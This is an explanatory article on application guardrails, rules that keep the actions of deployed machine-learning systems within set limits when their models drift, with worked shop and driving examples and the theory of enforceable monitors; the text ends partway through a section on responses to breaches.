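# Application guardrails: keeping the decisions of deployed machine-learning systems within set limits when their models drift

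## What an application guardrail is and how upstream drift reaches decisions

An application guardrail is an explicit rule about what a software system may do with the output of a machine-learning model. The system checks the rule after the model makes a prediction and before, or just as, the resulting action takes effect. An online shop might forbid its marketing software from sending discounts to more than a tenth of its customers. A carmaker might forbid its driving software from exceeding a certain speed in heavy rain. Both rules limit the system's actions without changing the model, so they can keep working after the model fails.

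A machine-learning model is a mathematical function fitted to past data. After release, the world changes, or somebody changes the software that supplies the data, and the model's inputs, outputs or accuracy no longer match what its builders tested. Engineers call this drift. A guardrail is a way to keep decisions within safety, legal or budget limits during drift, even when nobody has noticed it yet.

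Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) used the name "application guardrail" in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review that sorted findings from 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning systems into 20 recurring patterns. The practice is older; engineers at Google were recommending "action limits" in 2015.

### From data to action

Leest and colleagues explain their patterns with an invented online shop that tries to keep its customers from leaving, which also illustrates the chain from data to action. The chain starts with a table of users and a table of their visits. Scheduled jobs turn these source tables into features, the numbers that the model takes in, such as a customer's average weekly activity. The model uses the features to compute a prediction, the churn-risk score, which estimates how likely the customer is to leave. A decision policy then turns the score into an action.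 A simple policy might send a discount to everyone who scores above 0.7. The discount is the first point in the chain at which a mistake costs money or reaches a customer.

In symbols, with x for the features, f for the model and π for the policy, the prediction is ŷ = f(x) and the action is a = π(f(x)). This expression includes no check for a bad x. If scores rise generally, more customers pass 0.7 and get discounts, even though nobody has changed the policy. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the long-term burden of maintaining such systems, identifies hand-set thresholds like this one as a weakness, because the old number may no longer be valid once the model updates on new data.

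A model whose prediction is an input to a later decision is an upstream model. Real chains are longer, and the next thing downstream is often another model. Sculley and colleagues describe an upstream signal that has always been slightly miscalibrated. The model that consumes it has learned to compensate for the error, so it gets worse when someone quietly corrects the signal. They also describe "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's output from a file or a log without its owners' knowledge, so the owners can't tell which decisions a change will affect. The chain also loops back on itself, because a discount changes what the customer does next week, and that behaviour becomes part of the data.

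### Drift and pipeline faults

Feature drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). For example, a campaign aimed at older shoppers brings more of them to the site, which raises the average age in the data. The model may be as accurate as before, because the link between behaviour and leaving may be unchanged for every shopper.

Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of a model's outputs, P(Ŷ). For example, a model might score 8% of customers as being at high risk of leaving one month and 12% the next. You can't tell from the increase alone whether more customers are about to leave or the scores are wrong.

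Concept drift, usually the harmful kind of drift, is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between the inputs X and the outcome Y that the model tries to predict. For example, after a competitor cuts its prices, customers may visit as often as before but buy elsewhere. The inputs can look ordinary while the predictions are wrong, and engineers cannot check the predictions until they observe Y.

A pipeline fault comes from a change in the software rather than in the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that moves from old product numbers to new ones and keeps both as features to ease the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products, and a year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in.

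Terms for drift vary. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and practitioner sources, uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "label drift" for a shift in the predictions.

The kinds of drift are harder to tell apart on a dashboard than to define, because different causes can produce the same statistical alert. Leest and colleagues give the example of an alert that page visits from younger users have suddenly dropped. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's flash sale has changed what younger users do, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the input, somebody has to repair the pipeline.

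### How often models degrade and how late it shows

Most models get worse without maintenance. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on progressively later data. Quality fell with age in 91% of model-dataset pairs. The study replayed historical records without retraining the models, so a team that retrains every week should do better. Drift is worse in security because attackers adapt on purpose. Malware detectors trained on files from one period do well on files from around the same time but deteriorate quickly on files from months or years later.

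Figures from working companies are weaker evidence. In a 2026 survey by the software firm Radixweb, technical model drift accounted for 6.5% of the AI failures that respondents reported. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 91%, because the survey could count only failures that somebody had noticed and traced to drift, and drift is easy to miss. *ML-On-Rails* (Abdelkader, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying problem as silent failure, in which a model returns an answer whether or not its input made sense, and gives no error or warning.

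How late the discovery comes depends mostly on when the true outcome, which engineers call a label, becomes known. In the invented shop, churn labels come a month after the prediction. Labels for new malware can take days to years to settle. In fraud detection, some labels may never arrive, because once a bank blocks a payment, it may not be able to find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

Without labels, teams watch for changes in distributions. Naveed and colleagues describe data drift and label drift as proxies for a model's performance, but Leest and colleagues collected reports from practitioners, who agree that some shifts do no harm and some failures produce no detectable shift. When engineers set alarm thresholds without knowledge of the business, the alarms also tend to go off too often, and people tire of them.

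Meanwhile, the policy keeps making decisions. A shop that sends offers weekly and learns the results after a month will have sent about four rounds based on bad scores before anyone can measure the error directly. Better drift detection can shorten that interval but cannot guarantee eliminating it, which is why it makes sense to set a separate limit on what the system does in the meantime.

### A rule about what is allowed

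Leest and colleagues classify the information that a monitor can use by the part of the system it belongs to, its type and its form. An application guardrail belongs to the application, which turns predictions into actions. Its type is a norm, and its form is a logical rule, which software can evaluate as true or false. They describe such rules as boundaries that the system must not cross "even when upstream models degrade or drift".

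A guardrail differs from most monitoring in that it is based on a norm. A nominal property describes what data or behaviour normally looks like. In the survey's example, a user's weekly activity cannot exceed 168 hours. A normative property specifies what the system must or must not do, regardless of what is normal. Here the example is that retention offers should go to no more than 10% of users. The 168-hour limit follows from the length of a week, but someone chose the 10% limit and could have chosen 15%. A model cannot learn that limit from the customer data because the data contains no trace of the choice.

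Onnes (2022) argues in *Monitoring AI systems* that the norms for a system's behaviour have to come from people outside the system, because the training data may not contain them. The usual way to catch bad output is anomaly detection, which builds a model of normal behaviour from data and flags whatever that model rates as unlikely. Modelling intended behaviour in the same way would only produce another model of the same process, much like the one being supervised. Onnes gives the example of a bank that wants its loan decisions to stay fair. If the bank has treated one group unfairly for years, unfair refusals are the normal pattern, and an anomaly detector will pass them. Norms can also differ from place to place. For example, a treatment recommender trained on records from several hospitals still has to follow the protocols of the hospital where it is used.

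Several other checks go by similar names or sit nearby in the chain. The table sets them side by side, using the shop.

| Check | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Whether incoming records have the right format and possible values | Alert when the length of a visit is missing in more than 5% of records |
| Drift detection | Whether the distribution of inputs or predictions has moved | Alert when average activity departs from its level in the training data |
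| Inference guardrail | Whether an input or a prediction is acceptable, before the policy uses it | Discard a churn score when the model's confidence is too low |
| Chatbot content filter | Whether text going into or out of a language model is on topic, accurate and safe | Keep the shop's chatbot from giving medical advice |
| Application guardrail | Whether an action, or a total of actions, stays within its limit | Stop sending offers once a tenth of users have received one |

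Inference guardrails are the most similar to application guardrails, but they check predictions one at a time, so they can't enforce the many limits that apply to totals. For example, a model can produce a hundred thousand churn scores that are each valid and high-confidence, and the resulting offers can still exhaust the budget.

Most people now take "guardrail" to mean a content filter. A typical example is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. Developers use it to write "topical rails", which steer a conversation, and "execution rails", which check a language model's inputs and outputs for problems such as invented facts. According to Abdelkader and colleagues, a reply with these rails took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as one without them when they wrote. Such filters check only text. If a language model can issue refunds, it can send a polite,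 accurate message with a refund ten times too large, and only a rule on the refund will catch the error. The editorial *Advanced integration of large language models for autonomous systems* also places the check at the point where generated text is about to become an executable action, such as a database query or a driver alert.

### Action limits, and a thin literature

The 2015 Google paper gives an early outline of a guardrail in one short paragraph. For systems that act in the real world, for example by bidding on items or marking messages as spam, Sculley and colleagues advise engineers to set and enforce limits on actions as a sanity check. The limits should be "broad enough not to trigger spuriously", and hitting one should set off an automatic alert and lead a person to intervene or investigate. A few lines later, they add that relying on people to answer alerts can be brittle when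 time is short, and that an automated response is often well worth building. The paper doesn't explain how to choose the limits or report how often they stopped an action at Google.

That paragraph is one of only five sources behind the whole category in the 2025 survey. The other four are a mixed group:

- Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, present the methods of a European project, FOCETA, for monitoring and enforcing safety properties in simulation and in operation, with three automotive and medical systems as test cases. Among the project's results CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a tool that computes "shields", components that enforce a safety specification on a controller.
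- Langford and colleagues (2023) built MoDALAS, a framework in which a second neural network predicts how badly a rover's object detector will perform in, say, a cloud of dust, so that the rover can switch to a more cautious mode.
- Abdelkader and colleagues wrap a model in checks, mostly on its inputs, and try the design in a health app for people with type 2 diabetes.
- Onnes offers a conceptual analysis, with nothing built or tested.

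This is a thin base, because only the two works on autonomous machines deal directly with controlling what a machine does. *ML-On-Rails* allows for safeguards on the application's side, but its own checks mainly protect the model from bad input and explain its output. A follow-up user survey, *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), found that most participants considered the design valuable, but this doesn't show that it keeps decisions within set limits. Leest and colleagues caution that nobody has yet evaluated or compared how well their patterns work.

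Five probably understates how common the practice is, because the survey included only peer-reviewed work. It left out company blogs, white papers and experience reports, where engineers would probably describe a spending cap if they wrote about it at all. The category is best understood as a name for something engineers do, with little research under that name.

### The churn case

In the invented shop, drift reaches a decision after a routine software update. The new version of the code that records visits writes the length of each visit to a new field, in milliseconds. It keeps the old field for compatibility but leaves it empty on about 35% of events. The job that computes customer activity drops any visit where the old field is empty, so measured activity falls for people who are as active as ever. The model has learned to associate low activity with leaving, so churn scores rise. More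 customers then qualify for a discount, and retention offers go up by 22% in a week.

Every component has run as programmed. The model was retrained successfully four days earlier, so it looks healthy by the usual measure of staleness. Its accuracy is unknown because the labels won't arrive for a month.

The shop's alert reports a rise in the number of offers that the marketing department cannot explain, so the machine-learning team looks for the cause. Activity is down, but the age mix of the users, which influences activity, has not changed. There was no public holiday. The drop is the same in all groups of customers, whereas a competitor's campaign would have affected some more than others. The remaining possible cause is the pipeline, so the team traces the activity feature back to the table of visits and finds a chat message announcing the update. When they rerun the calculation on a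 copy of the data from before the update, activity, scores and offer counts all return to normal.

The case makes guardrails look slightly more necessary than they were, because a check for missing values in the table of visits, with an alert threshold of 5%, would have caught the fault before any extra offers went out. The alert is also closer to a nominal check than to a norm by the survey's own definitions, since a rise of 22% on last week is a departure from what is normal. The survey's example of a true norm, the cap at 10% of users, might not have been triggered. A shop that usually sends offers to 5% of its users would have reached 6.1%. The cap would have been useful if the fault had been larger or had continued for the month until the labels came in.

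### Why a limit on the action holds for any prediction

The case for guardrails rests on a short piece of logic. Let z be the situation in which the system acts (the weather, the number of offers already sent) and let S(z) be the set of actions that the limit permits in that situation. The guardrail compares the policy's choice, π(f(x)), with the set. If the choice lies in S(z), it goes ahead. If not, the guardrail substitutes some other action b that does lie in S(z), such as sending nothing. The final action a′ is therefore

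a′ = π(f(x)) if π(f(x)) ∈ S(z), and a′ = b otherwise.

Either way, a′ is in S(z), whatever number f produced. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, the data no longer resemble the training set, and nobody has identified the kind of drift. Checks earlier in the chain are less general. Data validation catches only faults that somebody wrote a rule for, and drift detection catches only those that shift a distribution far enough.

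The guarantee is general, but it covers only the limit. S(z) usually contains many actions, and the guardrail does not identify the best one. For example, a shop that stays under its cap can still send all its offers to the wrong people.

The guarantee also depends on z, the rule's information about the situation, which must come from a source other than the model whose failures the rule is meant to contain. Some of the driving studies that Leest and colleagues reviewed tie the permitted speed to rainfall, which is not one of the vision model's inputs. If a separate sensor measures the rain, the limit still holds when the vision model misjudges the road. But if the vision model also estimates the rain, a single failure can cause both a dangerous speed and a wrong rain estimate, so the rule may not forbid that speed.

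In the shop, a cap on the number of offers passes this test because the software can count the offers in its log of sent messages. A finance department might also ask for a rule such as "no discounts for customers who are unlikely to leave", but that rule fails the test. It looks like a norm on the action, but the software would need the churn score to apply it. In the week of the faulty update, the inflated scores that triggered the surplus offers would also have satisfied the rule, so it would have let them all through.

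## Writing a limit as a rule that software can check

A guardrail can check an action against the permitted set S(z) only if somebody has defined that set. The definition usually starts as a sentence in a policy document or a meeting, such as "we shouldn't be giving discounts to everyone". Software cannot evaluate that sentence until somebody rewrites it as a condition that is true or false of the recorded data at a given moment.

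### From a sentence to a rule

Writing the shop's limit on retention offers starts with naming the harm it should prevent, because the harm determines what to count. The shop should count money if it fears overspending, and customers if it fears teaching them to wait for discounts. Leest and colleagues describe a shop that worries about both exhausting its promotion budget and leaving campaign capacity unused, so it needs a minimum number of offers as well as a maximum. A cap on the share of users who receive offers protects the budget only roughly, since offers to a tenth of users cost far more at €50 each than at €2.

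The rule next needs a measurable quantity, defined exactly enough that two engineers would write the same database query. "10% of users" doesn't specify whether someone who gets two offers counts twice, or whether dormant accounts belong to the total. The choice of total matters during drift. If the shop counts only active users, and measures activity with the feature that the faulty update corrupted, the user base appears to shrink and the cap tightens for no good reason. The number of registered accounts is a safer total because it doesn't depend on that feature.

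The threshold means little without a time window. At 10% a week, the shop could send every customer about five offers a year. At 10% a year, nine customers in ten would get none. The type of window matters too: with calendar months, the shop can use one full allowance on 31 March and another on 1 April, which a rolling 30-day window prevents. (Choosing the number from past data is a matter for testing.)

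The last items are the conditions under which the rule applies, the permitted exceptions, and an owner who can change the rule and who answers for it when it stops something. Teams easily neglect ownership. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often document their monitoring rules only in Slack conversations or personal notes. The finished rule might read:

> In any rolling 30 days, at most 10% of registered accounts receive a retention discount. The limit excludes coupons that the support team issues by hand. The head of marketing owns the rule and may, in writing, raise the limit to 15% for up to seven days.

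Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a similar procedure for broader norms, using a home-care robot as their example. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users start from a principle such as human autonomy. They find a proxy for it, such as the user's assent, and match the proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken yes. Then they write a rule in a small formal language, of the form "when this event happens, do that within so many minutes, unless some condition holds". One rule is that the robot tells the user about a scheduled meal within ten minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later.

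The team may have to redesign the robot so that its abilities match the rules. For example, a robot cannot follow a rule that requires assent if it has no way to ask for it. If no combination of abilities and rules works, Calinescu and colleagues consider stopping the project a valid outcome.

Software must also be able to check a rule quickly and with little computation. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) takes up two older requirements for enforceable norms. A machine must be able to verify the norms with the time and resources available, and the check must be fast and use few resources at any time. A rule that needs an overnight calculation across the whole customer database can support a morning report, but the result would come too late to block an individual offer before it is sent that day.

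### Five kinds of limit

Limits differ in how much the software has to remember in order to check them.

| Kind of limit | Example | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | No refund exceeds €200 | The proposed refund |
| Running total | At most 10% of accounts get an offer in 30 days | A dated list of recipients |
| Rate of change | No price moves by more than 5% in a day | The price a day earlier |
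| Relation between quantities | Speed stays at or below 20 m/s when rain exceeds 5 mm/h | Two measurements from the same moment |
| Sequence in time | No login for three minutes after a failed attempt | The time of the last failure |

Each kind of limit has its own gap. A limit on the size of a single refund still permits five thousand refunds of €199. A limit on the rate of change needs an absolute limit as well, because a price allowed to rise 5% a day can more than quadruple in a month.

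### Signal temporal logic and margins

Engineers who work with cars, aircraft and medical devices often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. A formula combines comparisons, such as speed ≤ 20, with "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as "always" and "eventually within ten seconds". In this notation the rain rule is

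always (rain > 5 → speed ≤ 20),

with rain in millimetres per hour, speed in metres per second, and the arrow meaning "if … then".

The logic gives a margin as well as a verdict. An if-then statement is true when its first part is false or its second part is true, so the rain rule holds whenever rain is at most 5 or speed is at most 20. The margin of the first comparison is 5 − rain and that of the second is 20 − speed. Since only one of them has to hold, the margin of the whole is the larger:

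margin = max(5 − rain, 20 − speed).

At 8 mm/h and 18 m/s, the margin is max(−3, 2) = 2, so the car is 2 m/s below the speed limit set by the rule. At 8 mm/h and 23 m/s, it is max(−3, −3) = −3. A negative margin means the car has broken the rule. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, so a trip with readings of 2, 1 and −3 has a margin of −3. A falling margin can give the system warning before a breach, which a yes-or-no check cannot do.

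The formula has a flaw: it compares rainfall in mm/h with speed in m/s, which cannot meaningfully be compared. In light rain of 2 mm/h, at 18 m/s, it compares 3 mm/h with 2 m/s and returns 3. If an engineer switches the speedometer to km/h, the second term becomes 72 − 64.8 = 7.2, and the formula returns that instead. Changing units doesn't change the sign of the margin, so the software still reaches the same decision about whether the rule is met, but an alarm set on the size of the margin would go off at different times.

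The terms can be compared once each is divided by a scale in its own unit. A reasonable scale is how much the quantity might change while the car reacts. If that is 1 mm/h for rain and 2 m/s for speed, the reading at 8 mm/h and 18 m/s becomes max(−3, 1) = 1. This unitless result means that the car's speed is below its limit by as much as it might change while the car reacts. Choosing the scales takes judgement, and the written rule should include them along with the threshold.

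Even a scaled margin can be misleading when conditions are close to changing the limit. At 4.9 mm/h and 30 m/s the car obeys the rule, but slightly heavier rain would put it 10 m/s over the limit. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², would take five seconds to bring it back within the limit. A workable version of the rule therefore gives the car time to respond by requiring that, whenever rain exceeds 5 mm/h, speed falls to 20 m/s or less within ten seconds and stays there while the rain lasts.

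The same notation can express an operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed a system. Leest and colleagues class such a domain as a norm. For a small shuttle bus, it might require rain of at most 10 mm/h, visibility of at least 100 m, and a position inside the mapped area. All three conditions have to hold, so the margin is the smallest of the scaled terms and shows how close the bus is to the nearest edge of its domain. The bus can't control the rain, so the rule has to specify what it may still do outside the domain, such as pull over and stop.

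### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The theory of which rules software can enforce while a system runs comes from computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that check each step of a program and halt it before it takes a forbidden one. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, if a run of the system breaks the property, some finite opening part of the run has already broken it beyond repair. The offer cap is an example: once 11% of accounts have received discounts within 30 days, no later restraint changes that. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every complaint eventually gets a reply". Any finite run can still go on to satisfy it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies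 with Program Monitors*, write the two definitions as follows, where P(σ) means that the run σ satisfies the property:

- Safety: if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′.
- Liveness: for every finite run σ, there is a run τ that starts with σ and for which P(τ) is true.

Halting a system cannot enforce liveness. However long a complaint has waited, the reply may still come, and halting the system guarantees that it won't. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

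A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but some safety properties still cannot be enforced. "Every complaint gets a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property because a missed deadline cannot be undone, yet halting the program does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A monitor can block logins, so it can enforce a lockout after a failed attempt, but it can only observe the clock tick that breaches a deadline.

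A monitor can't control the rain, just as it can't control the clock. If a car is doing 25 m/s when the rain passes 5 mm/h, the change in weather breaks the strict version of the rule, and no monitor could have prevented this by vetoing the car's commands at that moment. One way around this uses another of Schneider's results, that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original. A flat limit of 20 m/s in all weather guarantees that the car obeys the rain rule, and it doesn't need a rain sensor. The drawback is that the car must drive slowly on dry roads too, and in the extreme case the stricter rule forbids everything.

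A monitor can enforce more requirements if it has responses other than halting. Ligatti and colleagues analysed monitors that can suppress an action or insert one of their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until the whole series is acceptable, then release it. Suppose the shop requires every batch of offers to end with an audit entry. An unfinished batch breaks this requirement, but adding the entry fixes it, so the requirement is not a safety property. A monitor can still enforce it by keeping the offers in a queue until the entry arrives.

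Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable "renewal" property. A renewal property accepts an endless run exactly when the run is acceptable at infinitely many points along the way. "Reasonable" means that a computer can decide whether any finite run complies, and that doing nothing complies. The class includes all reasonable safety properties and some liveness properties. They also require that a good enforcer's output always obeys the rule and that the enforcer leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged. False interventions violate the second requirement.

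The proof assumes that the monitor can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, this fails when the program needs a reply to an email, because the monitor must send the email to get the reply and cannot take it back afterwards. It also fails for actions that depend on timing, such as steering, because a car cannot queue its steering commands until the manoeuvre is complete. However, a monitor that can insert actions, such as braking, can enforce the ten-second version of the rain rule, as long as the brakes can slow the car in time on a wet road.

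Engineers can label each event to find out early which rules are enforceable. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), an attempt to write European data-protection law as enforceable rules, labels events as observable, causable or suppressable. In the shop, software can suppress an offer and cause a log entry, but it can only observe a customer leaving. The guardrail can enforce the maximum on offers by blocking them. To enforce the minimum, it would have to send offers itself and choose who gets them, which is the job of the model it is supposed to limit. The minimum is better as an alert to the marketing team.

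A rule covers only the actions that the people who wrote it identified. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can send, including ones "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If a shop caps its discounts but counts only the emailed ones, the discounts in its phone app can push the total over the cap.

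### Hard limits, soft limits and conflicts

A hard limit is one that the system cannot pass. A soft limit produces a warning, or an authorised person can override it. In the shop's rule, 10% is a soft limit for the head of marketing and 15% is a hard limit for everyone. The label has to match what the software can do. Calling a reply deadline "hard" does not help if the software can only detect that the deadline has passed.

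Hard limits can conflict and leave no permitted action, so S(z) is empty. Calinescu and colleagues found such a conflict in three short rules for their care robot. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call when the user is lying on the floor, but forbids it for several minutes if the user does not agree. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the rules both require and forbid the call.

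One suggested fix is to shorten the ban to one minute, which always leaves at least one of the two minutes free for the fire call. That works, but it also weakens the user's refusal when there is no fire. The conflict seems to arise because one action, "call emergency support", covers both an ambulance and the fire brigade. Splitting it into two actions would remove the conflict without shortening the ban.

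Software can find conflicts between rules before release. One tool that Calinescu and colleagues describe compares rules in pairs and checks for conflicts and redundancies. Another analyses the whole set and also detects rules that fail to prevent a known harm or are so strict that the system can't do its job.

Where conflicts are unavoidable, the rules need an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, present a method for setting this order from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. For a 45 km/h speed limit, a score of only 0 or 1 is of little use, because when a car has to break the limit, slight and severe violations would score the same. Censi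 and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed.

The rulebook then ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. A car may cross a double line to avoid a crash, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line.

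A partial ranking leaves some choices open. In another of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and can stop behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or swing wide into the next lane. Being blocked is the worst violation, so stopping is ruled out. But if nobody has ranked keeping in lane against keeping clear of obstacles, the rulebook doesn't determine which of the other two options the car should take. The car squeezes past if lane-keeping ranks higher and swings wide if clearance does.

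A rulebook always returns the least bad option, even when every option breaks some rule, so it can usefully supplement hard limits by choosing the fallback when S(z) is empty. The drawback is that, with a complete ranking, a lower rule counts only when the options tie on every rule above it. This usually does no harm, because most options tie with zero violations of "no collisions". But when every option breaks the top rule a little, a trivial difference on that rule outweighs any difference on the lower ones.

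Rulebooks also have to change over time and between countries. Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of edit preserve every strict preference a rulebook already expresses: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. A company can therefore use these edits to extend a general rulebook for a particular country while keeping its existing strict preferences. Adding a rule at the top has no such guarantee, though people will probably want to put a new rule there after an accident.

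### Norms that depend on context

Some norms have too many exceptions to list as "unless" clauses. A hospital's treatment protocol, for example, may depend on the patient's age, history and symptoms together. Onnes suggested describing a norm in two parts: what should or should not happen, and to whom and when that applies. With Dastani and Renooij, she then developed a way to check a black-box system, whose inner workings are unknown, against such norms.

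Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, propose that experts build one to represent acceptable behaviour, including context that the monitored system lacks. For an input i, an output o and a context c, the monitor computes

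conflict = log [ P(o | c) / P(o | i, c) ].

The value is positive when, according to the experts' network, the input makes the output less probable. *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, argues that the obvious threshold of zero flags the wrong cases. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and a symptom lowers the probability of one from 40% to 30%. The conflict is positive, but that diagnosis may still be the best answer. The researchers' replacement threshold varies with the context. In effect, it flags an output only when its probability, given the input and the context, is below 1/r, where r is the number of possible outputs. Here 1/r is 25%, so the diagnosis passes.

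Researchers tested three methods of flagging cases on a network for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, which doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped to build. Among 240 test cases, an older conflict measure flagged 28, the new measure with a threshold of zero flagged 12, and the new measure with a varying threshold flagged 5. Only one case was flagged by all three. With the varying threshold, the new measure flagged one particular diagnosis only for babies in the youngest age group who had been short of oxygen at birth, the kind of sensitivity to context the researchers wanted.

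The experiment cannot show which method is best, because nobody had established which of the 240 outputs were unacceptable. Also, the heart-disease network describes which diagnoses are probable, so a flag means that an output is unlikely, not that it is forbidden. This is close to the anomaly detection that Onnes had argued against. A fair test would need a network built from a real protocol, but the researchers say that building one was beyond the scope of their work. For now the method looks more useful for referring doubtful outputs to a person than for blocking actions.

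### Vague norms

Many important norms, such as "drive considerately" or "treat customers fairly", have no number in them. One objection to guardrails is that such norms lose their content when someone turns them into thresholds. A car can leave 1.5 metres when passing every cyclist and still intimidate pedestrians by creeping towards them at a crossing. Onnes makes a related point about loans, where it is unclear what "fair" would mean. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further, arguing that norms are a different kind of thing from rules, and that engineers can configure an AI system to follow rules but cannot build one that is governed by norms.

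The objection is right that a threshold is not the same as the norm it stands for. Some norms can't even be checked from a single record of events. For example, a record can't show whether a bank would have approved the same applicant with a different religion, because the bank never made that decision. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce a policy that depends on comparing a run with other possible runs. Software can check approval rates by group, but those rates don't show how the bank would have treated the same applicant with a different religion.

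A guardrail, however, only has to rule out some actions that nearly everyone would count as breaches of the norm. Passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres is inconsiderate on any reading, and so is tailgating, for which formal safe-distance rules exist. Meeting these limits doesn't make a driver considerate, and a company that advertised that it did would deserve the criticism. *Agency and Architectural Limits* itself concludes that people should manage such systems strictly as instruments, which is compatible with putting firm limits on what they do.

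Writing the rule down also exposes mistakes that a vague version, such as "respect the user's autonomy", hides. The care robot's rule on falls applies that principle by treating a lack of assent as a sign that the user doesn't want help. An unconscious user can't assent either, so the robot would wait for minutes before calling anyone. A reviewer who reads the rule can spot this problem and separate "refuses help" from "does not answer".

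## Enforcing the limit: where to check and what to do at the boundary

A written rule only takes effect when software checks each action against it and can stop or change the ones that fail. Where the check is placed determines which actions it covers, and how the software responds to a failed check determines whether the system ends up in a safe state or makes a different mistake.

### Where the check goes

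The check belongs at a point that every action has to pass. In the shop, the marketing job turns churn scores into offers, but the phone app also gives discounts, which an offer cap checked only in the marketing job would miss. If the job and the app both have to request coupon codes from the same service, the check belongs in that service.

A running total can also exceed its cap when requests arrive together. Suppose the cap leaves room for one more offer and two servers check the count at the same moment. Both read the same count and allow an offer, so the shop ends up one over the cap. The coupon service can prevent this by reading and updating the count in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

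In a machine, the equivalent point lies between the controller and the motors or brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a component that filters every command at that point. The filter is designed first to keep the machine within its limits and second to change the controller's commands as little as possible. The controller can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot, because the filter needs nothing from it except its commands. Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever they change the controller, which helps a team that retrains its model every week.

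If the check is in separate code, a faulty release of the model won't disable it. The check should also have its own inputs where possible, like the car's separate rain sensor.

The check can also contain mistakes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that adding a second check to supervise the first doesn't solve this, because the second can contain mistakes too. The usual solution is to keep the switching logic simple and plan the fallback in advance, so that the whole component is small enough to verify.

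### Safeguards run by the provider and by the developer

Many companies use a model that somebody else built, so they have to decide who runs which checks. In *ML-On-Rails*, Abdelkader and colleagues divide the work between the model's provider, who knows the training data and how the model behaved in tests, and the application's developer, who knows what the application needs. The developer can also write one safeguard that covers several models, even without access to their details. Abdelkader and colleagues consider it best to combine safeguards from both, though this costs more.

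In their own design, a request first goes through a format check, a test for inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the model, and a test for data unlike the training data. The model runs only after these checks, and an explanation of its prediction follows. The application receives a standard web status code: 200 for success, 400 for badly formed input, and 500 if the software detects an attack or unfamiliar data. In their health app, corrupted smartwatch readings set off the test for unfamiliar data, and the app recommended no activity.

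None of these checks limits what the application does with a valid prediction. In the follow-up survey, *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, some participants asked for boundaries on the model's output and ways to validate it. Even with those, the developer would have to enforce the shop's offer cap, because the provider doesn't know how many offers the shop has sent.

The status codes also leave the developer to decide how to respond. Code 500 conventionally means that the server has failed, and many programs then resend the same request, which doesn't help when the data are the problem.

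### Responses, from a log entry to a human decision

In the same survey, 30 practitioners were asked what should happen when a model in production departs from normal behaviour. Retraining received 21 votes, an alert 17, more monitoring 16 and replacing the model 10. None of these changes an action already under way, so a guardrail also needs responses that do.

The mildest response is to log the breach and let the action through. This suits a new rule whose threshold is untested on live decisions, because a week of entries shows how often the rule would have intervened. Logging limits harm only if someone reads the log. Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023), in *MLGuard*, propose writing the response into a contract around the model. In their example, a detector of epileptic seizures, the software logs a warning if a brain recording looks unlike the training data and raises an error if the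 recording has the wrong format. They had not yet tested the proposal.

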